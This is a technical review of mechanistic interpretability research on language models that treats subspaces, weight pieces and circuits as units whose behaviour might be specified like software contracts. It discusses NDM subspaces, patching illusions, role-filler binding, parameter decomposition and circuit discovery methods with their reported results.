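| How the subspaces were chosen | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 |
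| Principal components (better of two versions) | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

The previous-token test gave the clearest result. Patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the margin by 3.60, while patching the next most important one lowered it by only 0.03. The evidence is weaker for a specification such as "this subspace holds the subject's name". The uncorrected coefficient in the subject-name test was 0.50, so several subspaces shared the effect.

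The average of 0.71 is probably somewhat too high, because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using the same five tests, and other settings scored as low as 0.52. The settings also produced anywhere from 5 to 19 subspaces per layer, so people using NDM can get different lists of units, as they can with sparse dictionaries. The best average fell to 0.61 when the activations came from OpenWebText instead of a more diverse collection of text.

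For larger models, they used prompts with a false statement, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", and then asked for the prize again. A model can either copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, copied about 60% of the time. Huang and Hahn then patched in activations from two kinds of altered prompt:

- To disable recall, they replaced both mentions of the laureate with an invented name.
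- To disable copying, they replaced only the first mention.

One subspace with 256 of the model's 1,536 dimensions mattered only for recall. Patching it from the first kind of prompt made the model copy every time, while patching it from the second kind left the answers about the same. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, mattered only for copying. Gemma-2-2B had similarly specialised subspaces.

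These results suggest the split is meaningful, but they don't show what a contract for either subspace should specify. The detailed circuits are unknown, and Huang and Hahn warn that a subspace might hold supporting information, such as the fact that a name has appeared before, rather than the knowledge itself.

### Subspaces that change meaning

To find out what a subspace holds, Huang and Hahn took an activation, searched about 1.2 million others for those that pointed in a similar direction in that subspace, and looked for what the texts had in common. They sorted the 11 subspaces after layer 4 of GPT-2 Small as follows:

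- five hold slightly different versions of the most recent few tokens;
- one holds the previous token;
- one holds the position in the text;
- one holds the topic;
- one holds whether the current token is a repeat;
- two have no clear interpretation.

Most of these descriptions were consistent across inputs, but some depended on the context. The repetition subspace signals a repeat only if the current token is fairly uncommon and has occurred before. Otherwise it holds the current token. A subspace after layer 6 holds the output of induction heads when they have found a match, and mostly the current token when they haven't. In Qwen, the recall subspace holds something like "a first name" after the first part of a name, and the person's field once the name is recognisable.

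The subspace contract "holds the current token, or a repetition signal if the token is uncommon and repeated" may be true, but a later component can rely on it only if that component can tell the two cases apart. Programmers have the same problem with a union, which is a location that can hold several kinds of value. They normally store a tag next to it that indicates which kind is present, so that code reading the location interprets the value correctly. Huang and Hahn suggest that NDM may have failed to separate two subspaces in this case. If NDM did not fail, the specification has to change with the input.

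They also propose using subspaces to read circuits directly from the weights. Neither the split nor the weights depend on the prompt, so one could check which subspaces a head's matrices read from and which it writes to, and then link subspaces across layers. They compare the result to source code, with subspaces as the variables. They haven't built such a circuit yet, and doing so would require a split at every layer. (One split takes about two hours on a single GPU for GPT-2 Small.)

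A circuit of this kind would show where information can flow on any prompt, and would be useful as a frame condition. Whether information does flow there on a given prompt would still depend on attention.

### Can we trust subspace patching?

Most of the quantitative evidence for subspaces comes from patching, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a subspace can change a network's answer even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace for the task.

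Consider a state with two coordinates. The first, x, is 1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for the other, but no later component reads it. The second, y, is always 0, but a later component would add it to the answer's logit if it weren't. We patch from a prompt with state (1, 0) into one with state (−1, 0):

| What we patch | New state | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
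| Only the diagonal direction (1, 1) | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Only the diagonal direction (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

The first diagonal looks like a variable that controls the answer, but the patch works only by giving y a value that never occurs in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call y's direction dormant. The same problem can affect larger subspaces, because one can always add directions that hardly vary.

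Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces, though they say the examples advanced the field.

A newer objection concerns the size of the effects. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for patching the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching orthogonal parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the table above, +1 and −1 add up to 0. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only when patching the remaining parts has an opposite effect.

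Tanyel and Ayvaz also show that the training objective causes most of the excess. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they replaced it with an objective that aims for the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. This held across fourteen models at the site just before the output. If a contract states how much a variable moves the answer, a number from ordinary DAS could therefore be far too high. Patching the whole state as well can catch this with little extra compute.

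NDM is less vulnerable because its training doesn't use the model's output, so it can't favour subspaces with inflated effects. Huang and Hahn also point out that it would avoid the diagonal split. Since y is always 0, the coordinate along one diagonal determines the coordinate along the other, and NDM is trained to find subspaces that share little information. I think this answers the original illusion well, but the subspaces NDM finds in real models still share some information. Patching one of them can therefore create a combination of values that never occurs in normal runs, so a contract tested by patching should include the assumption that the combination is one that does.

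### Roles and fillers

A model also needs some way to record which word in a sentence is the subject. If it represented "cats chase dogs" as the sum of three word vectors, it couldn't distinguish that sentence from "dogs chase cats".

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks do this by multiplying vectors. Each word, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table that contains every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. The representation of the whole structure is

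E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where W and b turn the summed table into a vector of the right size.

To test this, they fitted the formula to a network's representations, replaced them with the formula's output, and let the network continue. The network's behaviour changed little or not at all. They found this kind of structure in seven large language models and studied one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language.

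The researchers also edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for combinations it hadn't been fitted to. For example, it worked for "scientist" as a subject when the fitting data contained the word only in other roles. This is evidence that the model doesn't store a separate, unrelated vector for every pair of word and role.

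A contract like "this subspace holds the subject" may still hold in this case, because all the products with one role vector form a fixed subspace. But the subspaces for different roles needn't be orthogonal, and NDM can only find orthogonal ones. For example, let each filler be a single number, and let the roles be r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The state is f₁r₁ + f₂r₂. Projecting it onto r₁ gives f₁ + 0.6f₂, which mixes the second filler into the first. Taking the dot product with (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly f₁, so a component can still read the variable, but only with the right vector.

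If we add a third role, r₃ = (0, 1), no vector can read f₁ alone, because it would have to be at right angles to both r₂ and r₃, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is. The contract for the subject then has to include the assumption that the other roles are empty or that their interference is small. McCoy and colleagues note that reading a role can still be quite accurate when the role vectors are not independent, but we can't guarantee an exact reading.

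Roles and fillers could, however, make contracts much shorter. With 10,000 words and 20 roles, there are 200,000 possible pairs but only 10,020 vectors. One contract could take the role r as a parameter and specify that reading r returns the word that fills it. This is closer to the contract for a copying operation than to one for a fixed feature. It would also need a rule for matching words to roles based on the sentence's structure.

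### Splitting the weights

Subspaces describe what a model stores, but a specification should also cover the computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the weights themselves, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ. Piece c receives a vector x and outputs (V_c · x)U_c, so it reads one direction and writes another. Δ is whatever the pieces don't cover, and training keeps it small.
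2. Train a second network to give every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position of each input. Training penalises high importance, so that few pieces count as important.
3. Multiply each piece by a strength m between g and 1. A piece with importance 1 must stay at full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.
4. Run the model with these altered weights and penalise any difference from its original output, measured by KL divergence.
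5. Choose some of the strengths at random and others by a search for the choice that damages the output most.

Another penalty discourages pieces from being important very often, since several unrelated mechanisms could otherwise share one. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

VPD has two predecessors. Attribution-based parameter decomposition introduced the idea of splitting the weights into sparsely used parts, and stochastic parameter decomposition reduced the compute required. The second method used only random ablation strengths, and researchers had applied it mainly to toy models and parts of GPT-2 Small. VPD's main addition is a search for damaging ablations.

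### The central condition as a contract

The condition that VPD aims for is that any set of pieces that includes all the important ones reproduces the model's output. This is very nearly a contract:

- Assumption: the input is x, and every piece that is important on x is at full strength.
- Guarantee: the output is close to the original model's, whatever the strengths of the other pieces.

VPD's condition is much stricter than requiring the important pieces to be sufficient by themselves. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so they would seem unimportant in a single test that removes them together. But removing just one changes the logit by 3, so both are important under VPD's condition.

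The condition also handles the earlier example in which head B makes up for 80% of the loss when head A is missing. The answer is 3 whenever head A is present, with or without head B, so only head A is important. But if head B made up for all of the loss, either head alone would meet the condition. The contract would be true in both cases, but we would have to choose which head to list as important.

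The strictness of VPD's condition matters when we combine explanations. Without it, a decomposition could have one made-up piece for every training text, each designed to reproduce the model's output on that text. Using only the important piece would give perfect results, but the pieces would amount to a lookup table. The condition rules this out because switching on the other pieces would ruin the output.

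If the condition holds, we can also merge the lists of important pieces for two inputs, and the merged list works for both. By merging lists, Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build up from single inputs to kinds of text, and eventually to the whole model.

The method also seems to avoid the splitting that affects sparse dictionaries. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. For transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The steady count is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that each run finds the same pieces.

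### How well the condition holds

They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It split 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 were important at any one position. The original model's loss was 2.71, and these were the losses without Δ:

| Strength of the pieces | Loss |
|---|---|
| All at full strength | 2.72 |
| Random strengths allowed by the importances | 2.84 |
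| Each piece's strength equal to its importance | 2.99 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training. The contract is thus roughly true for random ablations, though they make the model noticeably worse.

It fares much worse against ablations chosen to cause damage. The damage depends on how long the search runs:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original output |
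|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a great deal, and the contract is false for this model if "whatever the strengths of the other pieces" is taken literally.

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, but they don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable. A search can add up small amounts of noise from many unused pieces until the output changes, and a decomposition that prevented this might have to leave out short descriptions that are useful in practice. They suggest requiring robustness only to ablations someone might realistically perform. A contract would then limit its assumption to a stated set of ablations. Even if a search found no damage within that set, this wouldn't prove that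 none was possible.

Even a fairly weak search can reveal flaws in descriptions that otherwise look convincing. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that raise this to 0.895 when used alone. The six form two sensible pathways, one for the princess's gender and one for the verb. But they don't guarantee the word, because four steps of search over the other pieces brought its probability below 0.0005. When the search was included in the selection process, the resulting list of 150 pieces kept the probability at 0.443.

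### Pieces that span heads

VPD doesn't assign pieces to heads, and most pieces in the attention layers span several heads. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing that query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

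A pair of pieces has a simple formula. If the current position has the vector x and an earlier one has the vector y, the pair contributes

(V_query · x) × k × (V_key · y)

to a head's attention score. The number k depends on the head and on the distance between the two positions, but not on the text. For the pair above, k is large at short distances in several heads. This is a good candidate for a contract, because it specifies part of where the heads attend, which transcoder circuits leave unexplained. It also avoids having to decide which heads belong to a group. But it specifies only a contribution to the score. The head's actual attention depends on how this score compares with the scores of other positions, to which all the other pairs contribute.

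Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It works mainly in one head, with two key pieces. One responds to "it" and the other responds most strongly to "there". The pair for "it" detects phrases like "it is", but sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A contract stating that this pair finds the verb's subject would therefore be wrong. It would be more accurate to state that the pair raises the score of earlier occurrences of "it".

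### Editing one piece by hand

A correct contract should let an engineer change one part and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a component of the weights in the third MLP block that is active after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They left the direction it reads unchanged and replaced the direction it writes with the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

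The edit relies on the piece being active on emoticons and hardly anywhere else, because any other text that activated it would also get an "o". The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA did less damage to the text near emoticons than the edit did, but more to text in general. With 947 examples, it did less damage to both.

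Editing by hand may be attractive when there are few examples, but this was a favourable case. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked the task because a few of the model's pieces seemed to be only for emoticons. Some other pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether V · x was positive or negative, and editing one of these could easily have side effects.

### Importance depends on the input

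Each piece can be described independently of context, because "adds (V · x)U" is exact for every input. The description takes 1,536 numbers for a piece of an attention matrix and 3,840 for a piece of an MLP matrix, far fewer than a head's full function requires.

A second network calculates the importance of each piece from the model's activations at all layers, so finding out which pieces the contract's assumption covers on a new prompt requires running both networks. This is like having to execute a function before finding out which contract applies to the call.

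The query piece for "is" and "seems" shows why importance can't be determined from the piece alone. It responds strongly to "is" in both "she is" and "it is", but it is usually important only in the second, because the matching key is present only there. A readable condition such as "important on such verbs after 'it' or 'there'" would be right most of the time. If researchers could write such a condition for every piece, they would no longer need the second network. In one test, a language model had to spot the one text that didn't belong with a piece's other texts. VPD's pieces did about as well as transcoder features, provided that the researchers ignored very low importances. Many pieces therefore have a recognisable theme, but a theme is much less precise than a condition like the one above.

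Without such conditions, the description is short only for one input at a time. The 205 pieces that matter at an average position contain 1% to 3% as many numbers as the model's 28 million non-embedding weights. All 10,000 pieces together contain 15 to 38 million numbers, so a contract that listed them would save little or nothing.

Changing one word in a sentence can also change much of the list. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced "princess" with "prince", they got a list of 160 pieces for predicting "his". Only 95 of the original 150 pieces were on it at the same positions. If VPD's condition held exactly, the merged list of 215 would work for both sentences, but every new sentence could make it longer.

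## Circuits

VPD produces a new list of important pieces for every prompt, but researchers who look for circuits want one list that covers a whole task, such as completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. A circuit is a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and its edges are connections that carry one component's output to another's input.

Circuits are appealing units to specify because each is defined by the task it performs, whereas nobody knows in advance what a given attention head does. The specification for a copying circuit would be that, on copying tasks, the subgraph gives the same answer as the full model.

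### How researchers find a circuit

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) lists 80,581 connections in Pythia-1.4B, a fairly small model. Researchers find the connections that matter for a task by comparing pairs of prompts. In the paper's copying task, the clean prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones, so there is no longer a match to copy from.

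They searched with a method called ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which works like this:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store what every connection carries.
2. Make one connection carry its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. If this changes the output by less than a set threshold, leave the connection corrupted for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the other connections. Those that still carry clean values at the end are the circuit.

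ACDC is slow because it tests connections one at a time. Faster methods estimate the importance of everything at once with a formula like this:

score = (activation on the corrupted prompt − activation on the clean prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the answer's score changes as the activation changes. A method called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Another method, RelP, uses a modified gradient that treats attention weights and a few other quantities as constants.

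These estimates can be poor. In the four larger Pythia models that Makou and colleagues tested, ACDC's circuits gave the right answer on 88% to 96% of prompts, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of connections were right on only 2% to 15%.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP-IG wrongly gives every point on the path equal weight. Suppose an activation moves from 0 to 0.9 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 0, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 1. It contributes 0.1 to the change in the output, but EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 1 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets 0.5. Wu et al.'s method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation moves at that point, which gives 0.1. When they repeated the search on fresh samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits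 were at least as similar to each other as EAP-IG's, and often more similar.

### How they score it

The usual score is faithfulness. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as

F = (y_circuit − y_corrupt) / (y_clean − y_corrupt)

where y is some measure of the answer, such as the margin between the right name and the wrong one. If the margin is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2.6 when only the circuit carries clean values, then F = 3.6 / 4 = 0.9.

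A ratio like this is awkward as a guarantee. Wu and colleagues describe a prompt on which a circuit with 31 connections was off by 0.267 from the ideal score of 1, while larger circuits for the same prompt were off by as much as 80. They found that such extreme values mostly occur when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, so the denominator is close to zero. If the model shifts its answer by 0.01 and the circuit shifts it by 0.21, F is 21 although the shifts differ by only 0.2. Limiting that difference directly would make a better contract.

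Makou and colleagues measure that difference with KL divergence, and add three other scores:

- sufficiency: accuracy when only the circuit carries clean values;
- necessity: accuracy when the circuit is corrupted and everything else is clean;
- minimality: the share of all connections that the circuit contains.

Their circuits look good by these standards. In Pythia-1.4B, they contain about 2.8% of the model's connections. Corrupting the circuit reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less in every model, and every circuit outperformed 100 random subgraphs of the same size.

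### What the contract assumes

Written out in full, the contract that these experiments test is narrower than "this subgraph gives the model's answer":

- Assumption: the prompt belongs to the task, and every connection outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt.
- Guarantee: the output is close to the intact model's.

The circuits rely on the rest of the network to supply values that resemble those from a similar prompt. When Makou and colleagues set the other connections to zero instead of using values from a corrupted prompt, accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance. When they used averages, circuit accuracy was between 14% and 68%, depending on the model. A corrupted prompt has the same length, format and kind of words as the original, and the model apparently depends on some of these similarities.

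The intact model doesn't meet this assumption either, because its other connections carry clean values. A circuit test therefore shows that the circuit is enough in one setting, but not that the rest of the network can vary arbitrarily without affecting the answer. VPD's condition is meant to support that stronger claim, but a determined search found cases where it fails.

### Recurrence and specificity

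The components most important for a task may differ from one prompt to the next, and they may also be important for every other task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured both on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the task with two names, a multiple-choice question about colours, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

The researchers found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task by taking the top 10% of components. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For example, if three prompts have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}, the task's circuit is {a, b, c}. It includes three quarters of each of the first two circuits and half of the third, so reuse is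 about 67%.

They then set each task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts:

necessity = (accuracy without a random set of equal size − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing another task's circuit

| Components | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
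|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks recur across prompts but aren't specific to one task. Removing the circuit for addition hurts performance on addition about as much as removing the circuit for science questions does. Circuits made of neurons are task-specific, but hardly any neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Reuse is practically zero if a neuron must appear in 85% of prompts, rather than half, to count as reused.

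I think EAP-IG's gap is near zero partly because of which components it selects. Its addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B and 24 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B. Removing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin any task, so there is little room for a gap. Too few MLP blocks also remain outside the circuit to form a random set of the same composition, which makes the necessity figure hard to interpret. RelP's average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gap is about 13 points. In the other three models, it is between −1 and 1.

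The two methods also select different components. Their circuits for the same task have a Jaccard index (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Changing the method therefore changes the circuit more than changing the task does, so a contract that lists components has to include the method used to select them.

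### Features don't escape the trade-off

One would hope that sparse dictionary features combine the advantages of both, because a feature is supposed to stand for a property that many prompts share. The researchers repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B:

| Components | Mean reuse | Specificity gap (share of intact accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91% or more on every task | −0.2% |
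| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Feature circuits behave much like neuron circuits but are about a tenth the size. Most of the improvement in reuse comes from addition, where reuse rises from 4% to 41%. Larger dictionaries didn't help on the three tasks where the researchers tried them. Features might still do better in other models, since the researchers tested only one model with one family of dictionaries.

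The task with two names suggests why reuse is so low. Removing the 256 features common to at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features lowered the right name's log-probability by 12 to 20. The researchers conclude that the common features represent the prompt's format, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. As with pointer-like features, the operation stays the same while its inputs vary, so a list of features can't specify it.

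The size of the units also explains part of the trade-off. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can both use the block while using entirely different neurons. The claim that the block is involved is therefore true for many prompts but rules out very little. Naming a particular neuron is more informative, but the claim then holds for fewer prompts.

### Shared machinery

A circuit's contract can hold even when the circuit has low specificity, meaning that other tasks also use it. A subgraph that handles science questions can still satisfy the contract "on addition prompts, this subgraph gives the model's answer", just as a swap function can meet its specification while many programs call it. But the subgraph would fail a removal contract, such as "deleting this circuit disables addition and nothing else".

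The researchers suggest that models may develop reusable parts, and that this reuse may help them generalise. Older evidence supports this view. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the task with two names to one where GPT-2 Medium reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were the same. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads then copy a word from a list of candidates. Between these two steps, inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name in the names task, while different heads steer them towards the right object in the colour task.

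GPT-2 Medium was only 49.6% accurate on the colour task. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads changed as expected from the names circuit. This is stronger evidence than overlap, because they used findings from one task to predict the result of an intervention in another. It also suggests a contract for part of a circuit, in which the inhibition heads mark certain positions and the movers then copy from one of the remaining candidates.

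*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that two circuits may share a component because their tasks use the same algorithm or because every task needs that component, so overlap alone does not show a shared algorithm. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six circuits. Fourteen are MLP blocks, whose role the researchers did not study, and three are attention heads. One head sends 7.9 times as much attention to the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, and the other two attend to whichever words are relevant to the current task. A specification for these components would have to describe general functions, and "attends to the relevant words" is too vague for that.

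Addition is the only task that clearly has components of its own. The researchers compared circuits in pairs, using only components that appeared on every prompt. Removing the components that addition didn't share with the other task in the pair reduced accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

### Many circuits for one task

Makou and colleagues tested whether a model handles prompts differently when their circuits differ, by changing only how common the words in a copying task were. They used four bands of word frequency and a mixture, and ran ACDC three times for each on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

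In Pythia-1.4B, most of the structural variation between the circuits found for rare and common words comes from the circuit search. Circuits from different word-frequency bands have an average overlap of 0.37, but circuits from separate runs on the same band average only 0.39. Low overlap alone therefore doesn't show that the model uses different circuits for rare and common words. The difference between the two averages is small but statistically reliable in all five models.

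The researchers tested whether the differences matter by starting with the connections that all five conditions share, then adding the connections found for only one condition and measuring accuracy on every condition. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition the added connections came from and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 0.010. The supposedly specialised connections therefore help almost equally on all five conditions. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original one.

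They also replaced the model's internal state at the last word with its state on another prompt, from either the same band or a different one. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the new state at least 94% of the time, and it made no difference whether the two prompts shared a band.

Connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in models above 70 million parameters. Those shared by all five recover only 14% to 71%, with the lowest figure in the largest model.

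The circuits are not quite interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the circuits for common words. Still, a contract tested only on common words would fail more often on rare ones.

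The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose between "is" and "are". The circuits again transferred well and had a shared core that was nearly sufficient, but circuits from rarer words had no advantage this time.

### Could the test have missed a real difference?

To check that a test for interchangeable circuits can also detect circuits that are not interchangeable, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table it memorised in training. Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts of the model.

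The circuit tests detected this in all six models. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between runs, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Adding connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. This makes the result for word frequency much more convincing. But a split between attention heads and MLP blocks is easy to detect, and the tests might miss two mechanisms in a language model that share most of their components. ACDC also keeps or drops each connection at all token positions at once, so it can't detect whether two bands use the same connection at different positions.

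### Connections that the circuit doesn't list

The result also depends on what counts as inside the circuit. In edge-level scoring, only the listed connections carry clean values, while in source-level scoring, all of a component's outgoing connections carry them if any one is listed. For example, if 50 later components read a head's output and the circuit lists only one of these connections, source-level scoring keeps all 50 clean.

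The more generous scoring raised accuracy for the core shared by all five conditions by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, where edge-level accuracy was 0.12. Makou and colleagues note that most circuit research uses the more generous scoring.

Source-level scoring is acceptable for a contract about whole components, but such a contract should list components rather than connections. A contract that lists connections and passes only at source level depends on connections it doesn't list, like a function that passes its tests only because it reads an undeclared global variable.

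### Different templates

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because a task can have countless templates, meaning the fixed wording around the words that change. They varied the template and identified a circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups had almost nothing in common. Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and others that found similar families of circuits for the task with two names.

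Wu and colleagues also tested one circuit on a prompt from another template. They took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the intact model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. With the circuit from the first prompt, the wrong form's probability was 0.22 higher.

These two prompts require rather different computations. In the prompt about senators, the noun that determines the verb is at the beginning, so attention has to move its grammatical number to the last position. In the other prompt, that noun is the last word, so the model can read its number there. A linguist would call both subject-verb agreement, but they could easily be separate tasks for a transformer. This may explain the two groups, though Wu and colleagues don't give this explanation.

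The experiments therefore mostly vary different things:

| What differs between the prompts | Overlap of the circuits | Result of using a circuit on the other kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the words (Pythia-1.4B) | 0.37 | 86% correct, compared with 88% on its own kind |
| Ten unrelated words removed (Pythia-160M) | 0.54 | 80% correct, compared with 83% on its own kind |
| Copying or memorised answer (small transformers) | 0.21 | 58% correct, compared with nearly 100% on its own kind |
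| Sentence template (GPT-2 Small, one pair) | 0.13 | Favours the wrong verb form |

The second row shows that a new template doesn't always require a new mechanism, since the circuit still transfers when the prompt's format changes but the rule stays the same. Circuits seem to stop transferring when the computation changes, which happens with only some changes of template.

Wu and colleagues rely mainly on overlap, but Makou and colleagues show that circuits with low overlap can perform the same function. Near-zero overlap together with a failed transfer is good evidence of separate mechanisms. The evidence is weaker for the small code models that Wu and colleagues also tested, where circuits for different templates had overlaps of 0.21 to 0.45. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The rule is the same in print statements, error messages and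 the other templates, so these circuits could well be interchangeable. Testing each circuit on the other templates would show whether they are.

Training a model with mostly zero weights did not merge its circuits, although Wu and colleagues had hoped it would. On the quotation-mark task, the average overlap between circuits was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with similar loss. Increasing the sparsity raised the overlap between templates, but also between different tasks.

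### One subgraph, a core or a class

If several circuits do the same job, it is unclear which one the specification describes. Suppose a network can copy a word using connections a and b plus any one of x, y and z. One search returns {a, b, x} and another returns {a, b, y}.

A contract for {a, b, x} is true, but it wrongly suggests that deleting x would stop the copying. The model would still copy because y and z would remain. The contract also looks outdated as soon as another search returns a different circuit, even though the model has not changed.

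Keeping only what all the circuits share gives {a, b}, which can't copy anything. This is probably why the strict core does so badly in Pythia-1.4B. A majority vote works better if most searches choose x. But if the searches divide evenly among x, y and z, none of the three has a majority, so the core omits them all. The 99% result shows that majority cores work in the Pythia models above 70 million parameters, but anyone who uses one elsewhere would have to test it again.

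The most accurate contract describes the whole class: a, b and at least one of x, y and z. It correctly predicts that deleting x alone is harmless but deleting x, y and z is not. Such a contract is hard to write for a real model. Makou and colleagues have only a sample of the class, 15 circuits per model. They also can't tell whether the models contain several independent routes or whether ACDC is choosing arbitrarily among connections that each matter a little. And a larger subgraph isn't necessarily a member of the class, because some components, such as the copy-suppression head, make the right answer less likely.

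Software contracts avoid this problem because they specify behaviour and leave the implementation open. A similar contract for a circuit would specify the operation it performs, such as "if the last five words occurred earlier, the word that followed them gets the highest logit". Each circuit that passes the tests is then one implementation, and the majority core is a reasonable starting point for editing or monitoring the operation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, because the stable organisation may lie at a higher level than the components that first looked natural.

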